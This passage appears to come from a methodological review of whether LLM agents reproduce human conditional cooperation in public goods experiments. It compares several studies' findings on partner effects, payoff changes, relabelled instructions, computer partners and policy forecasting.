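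Without the programmed cooperators, the models typically began by giving about 55% of their tokens and then gave less. With DeepSeek-V3 as the reference model, Hu and colleagues estimate the following changes in what the models themselves gave:

| Programmed cooperators in the group of ten | Change in giving per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −3.1 |
| One | −0.2 |
| Two | +1.2 |

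Showing individual contributions slowed the decline about as much as adding one cooperator. Gemini's contributions rose the most over the rounds. GPT-4.1's contributions started highest but declined fastest when there were no programmed cooperators. Hu and colleagues report no separate effect of knowing when the game would end.

This is good evidence that the models were not following a fixed script, because only their partners had changed. It is weaker evidence that they respond as people do. Adding a second generous partner strengthened the effect here but weakened it among Suri and Watts's players, though the groups and payoffs also differed. Hu and colleagues did not include programs that gave nothing, so their experiment does not show whether the models would have given less if their partners gave nothing.

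After the tenth round, each model played a single game with "9 new strangers" and no programmed cooperators, keeping only a summary of its earlier beliefs. DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini gave generously and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The number of cooperators a model had met before had no significant overall effect on how much it gave, though GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more than otherwise expected if it had played with two cooperators and contributions had been visible.

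Hu and colleagues conclude that the models adapted to their group without adopting a norm of cooperation. When the group had more cooperators, the models underestimated what others would give and gave less relative to their own expectations, which the researchers interpret as free riding.

Ordinary conditional cooperation could produce all of these results. For example, a player that always gives 0.8 times what it expects from others will fall 8 percentage points short of its expectation when it expects 40%, and 12 points short when it expects 60%. Players who revise their expectations slowly will also underestimate a group whose contributions are rising, just as the Zurich students overestimated groups whose contributions were falling. A conditional cooperator has no reason to keep giving generously to strangers just because an earlier group was generous. In the last game, the models' cooperation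 depended on who they played with, but no people took part in the experiment, so this result does not distinguish the models from people.

### Changed payoffs

How much people give in response to others' contributions depends on the payoffs. In the Dominant game, each of a player's first seven tokens earns more in the pool than it would if the player kept it. Typical strong conditional cooperators in this game gave 7 tokens when the others gave 3. An agent that gave 3 would be copying the others' contribution.

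In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models in a game with a group target. Six players start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group gives less than the target of 120 units, or 20 each if shared equally, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. On average, the group does best by giving nothing when the probability of catastrophe is below one half, and by giving exactly 120 units when it is above one half.

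In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but it cannot explain giving at zero risk, where a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues therefore looked at how much the models gave at zero risk under different instructions.

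| Model | Ordinary instructions | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, and only the player's own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

A model may therefore fail a changed-payoffs test because it did not take earning money to be its goal. However, stating the goal did not make most models weigh the size of the risk. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at 10% risk (7.7 units) and a full share at 90% (20.1 units).

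The models were more sensitive to their partners than to the risk. Huynh and colleagues grouped each one with five programs that always gave 0, always gave 2 or always gave 4. For four of the models, the kind of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in their total contributions, while the risk and its interaction with the partner explained at most 5%.

That does not make these models conditional cooperators. Gemini gave its usual amount until the target was reached or out of reach, then stopped. Its total varied with its partners because their contributions determined when it stopped. Qwen gave more than usual when its partners gave nothing. Qwen and Grok also kept giving after the outcome was settled, although some of this may have been due to arithmetic mistakes, since the instructions did not show the running total.

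Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate conversations, whether giving an equal share or giving nothing would earn more. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but in the game they gave almost the same amounts whatever the risk. A model's contribution schedule could differ from what it gives in the game in the same way.

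### Relabelled actions

Swapping the order of two actions or renaming them does not change the game, so an agent following a stable rule should respond the same way. Bin Tareaf found that agents do not always do so. Huynh and colleagues reworded their instructions twice without changing the rules of the game. Four models gave nearly the same amounts each time, but Grok's average fell from 35.1 units to 20.6 under one rewording.

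Changing the language is a less clean version of this test because translations differ slightly in meaning. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models playing a public goods game cooperated 40% to 60% of the time at first, and cooperation then tended to fall faster in Vietnamese than in English. The paper suggests that the models interpret early free riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese. The trajectories alone cannot show this, because a model with the same expectations in both languages but a flatter schedule in Vietnamese might produce the same fall. Asking for expectations and schedules in both languages would distinguish these explanations.

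If relabelling changes the height of a model's schedule but not its slope, the model still responds to others in the same way, although its average has changed. If the slope changes, the rule holds only for that model with that wording, and researchers should either average over many wordings or limit their claims to the one they used. They should also make the same changes when testing people, who may be sensitive to such details too.

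Bin Tareaf proposes three levels for claims about simulated groups. A claim is exploratory if it holds for one model. It is robust if it holds under most changes of wording and design in at least three model families and does not reverse when the payoffs do. It is transferable if it also matches human data and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in people. Nothing in SILICA was transferable, and only the formation of naming conventions was robust. The levels are useful, but they would be stricter if a claim about cooperation also had to hold after a change of partner.

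### Partners that are computers

In the test that is hardest to score, experimenters tell the agent that its partners are computers and that nobody else gains from what it gives. An agent that gives to help others should then stop giving, so stopping might look like the right answer.

But a simulation should do what people do, and many people in the Lausanne and Prague experiments didn't stop. An agent simulating the Prague students should have a slope of about 0.5 in the ordinary table and 0.3 in the table of meaningless numbers. An agent with slopes of 0.5 and 0 would fit the social theory of conditional cooperation better than the students did, but it would be a worse model of them. If both slopes were 0.5, the agent would be ignoring whether the numbers meant anything, which did make a difference to the students.

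The right benchmark also depends on the dispute over confusion. If thorough instructions would stop people from conditioning their cooperation on what computers do, an agent meant to represent well-informed people should stop too. Until the dispute is settled, the safest comparison is to give people and agents identical instructions and measure how much each group's behavior changes between human and computer partners.

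Shirado and Christakis told some players which neighbours were programs, and one way of using the programs to raise cooperation still worked. But each player's cooperation also benefited other people in the group, so this does not show how people behave when no other person benefits.

### Forecasting and intervening

An agent's purpose determines how many of these tests it has to pass. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that an aggregate match may be enough to forecast a limited outcome under conditions close to those of the original experiment. A laboratory that wants to predict roughly how much the next group of similar students will give, in the same game with the same instructions, can use a scripted agent if the script is accurate. To predict how many students will give nothing as well, it needs agents that also reproduce the spread of contributions.

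Predicting the effect of a new policy requires knowing the rule people follow when they respond to others' contributions. Suppose a city replaces the free rider in the worked example and promises 20 tokens in every round. The three matching agents would then give a total of 419 tokens over ten rounds, compared with 81 alongside the free rider. Scripted and self-copying agents would give 81 in both cases. A planner who used them would conclude that the city's contributions do not lead others to give more, even though these agents predicted contributions without the policy perfectly.

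Shirado and Christakis's experiment shows what such a prediction would involve with real people. Besides the programs that simply cooperated, they tested others that also offered people changes to their network:

| What the programs offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A new tie to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie to someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

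People's response rule gives a reason to expect one policy to succeed and the other to fail, whereas a simulation that reproduced only the usual decline in all-human groups would give none. Shirado and Christakis estimate that people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated, and less likely when they had more neighbours in total. Cutting a tie to a defector therefore makes a person more likely to cooperate, because they have fewer neighbours but just as many cooperating ones. The programs that offered new ties to cooperators also offered them to defectors, who could then connect to cooperators and discourage them.

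Even a rule that fits past behaviour well may fail if the policy creates situations that nobody has observed. If the others never gave more than 10 tokens in the original data, a model might learn to match them up to 10 but not learn how people respond when the others give 20. Hump-shaped contributors, for example, would give less at 20 than at 10. A contribution schedule covers the whole range, so it is a useful check before simulating a policy meant to produce more cooperation than the original groups achieved.
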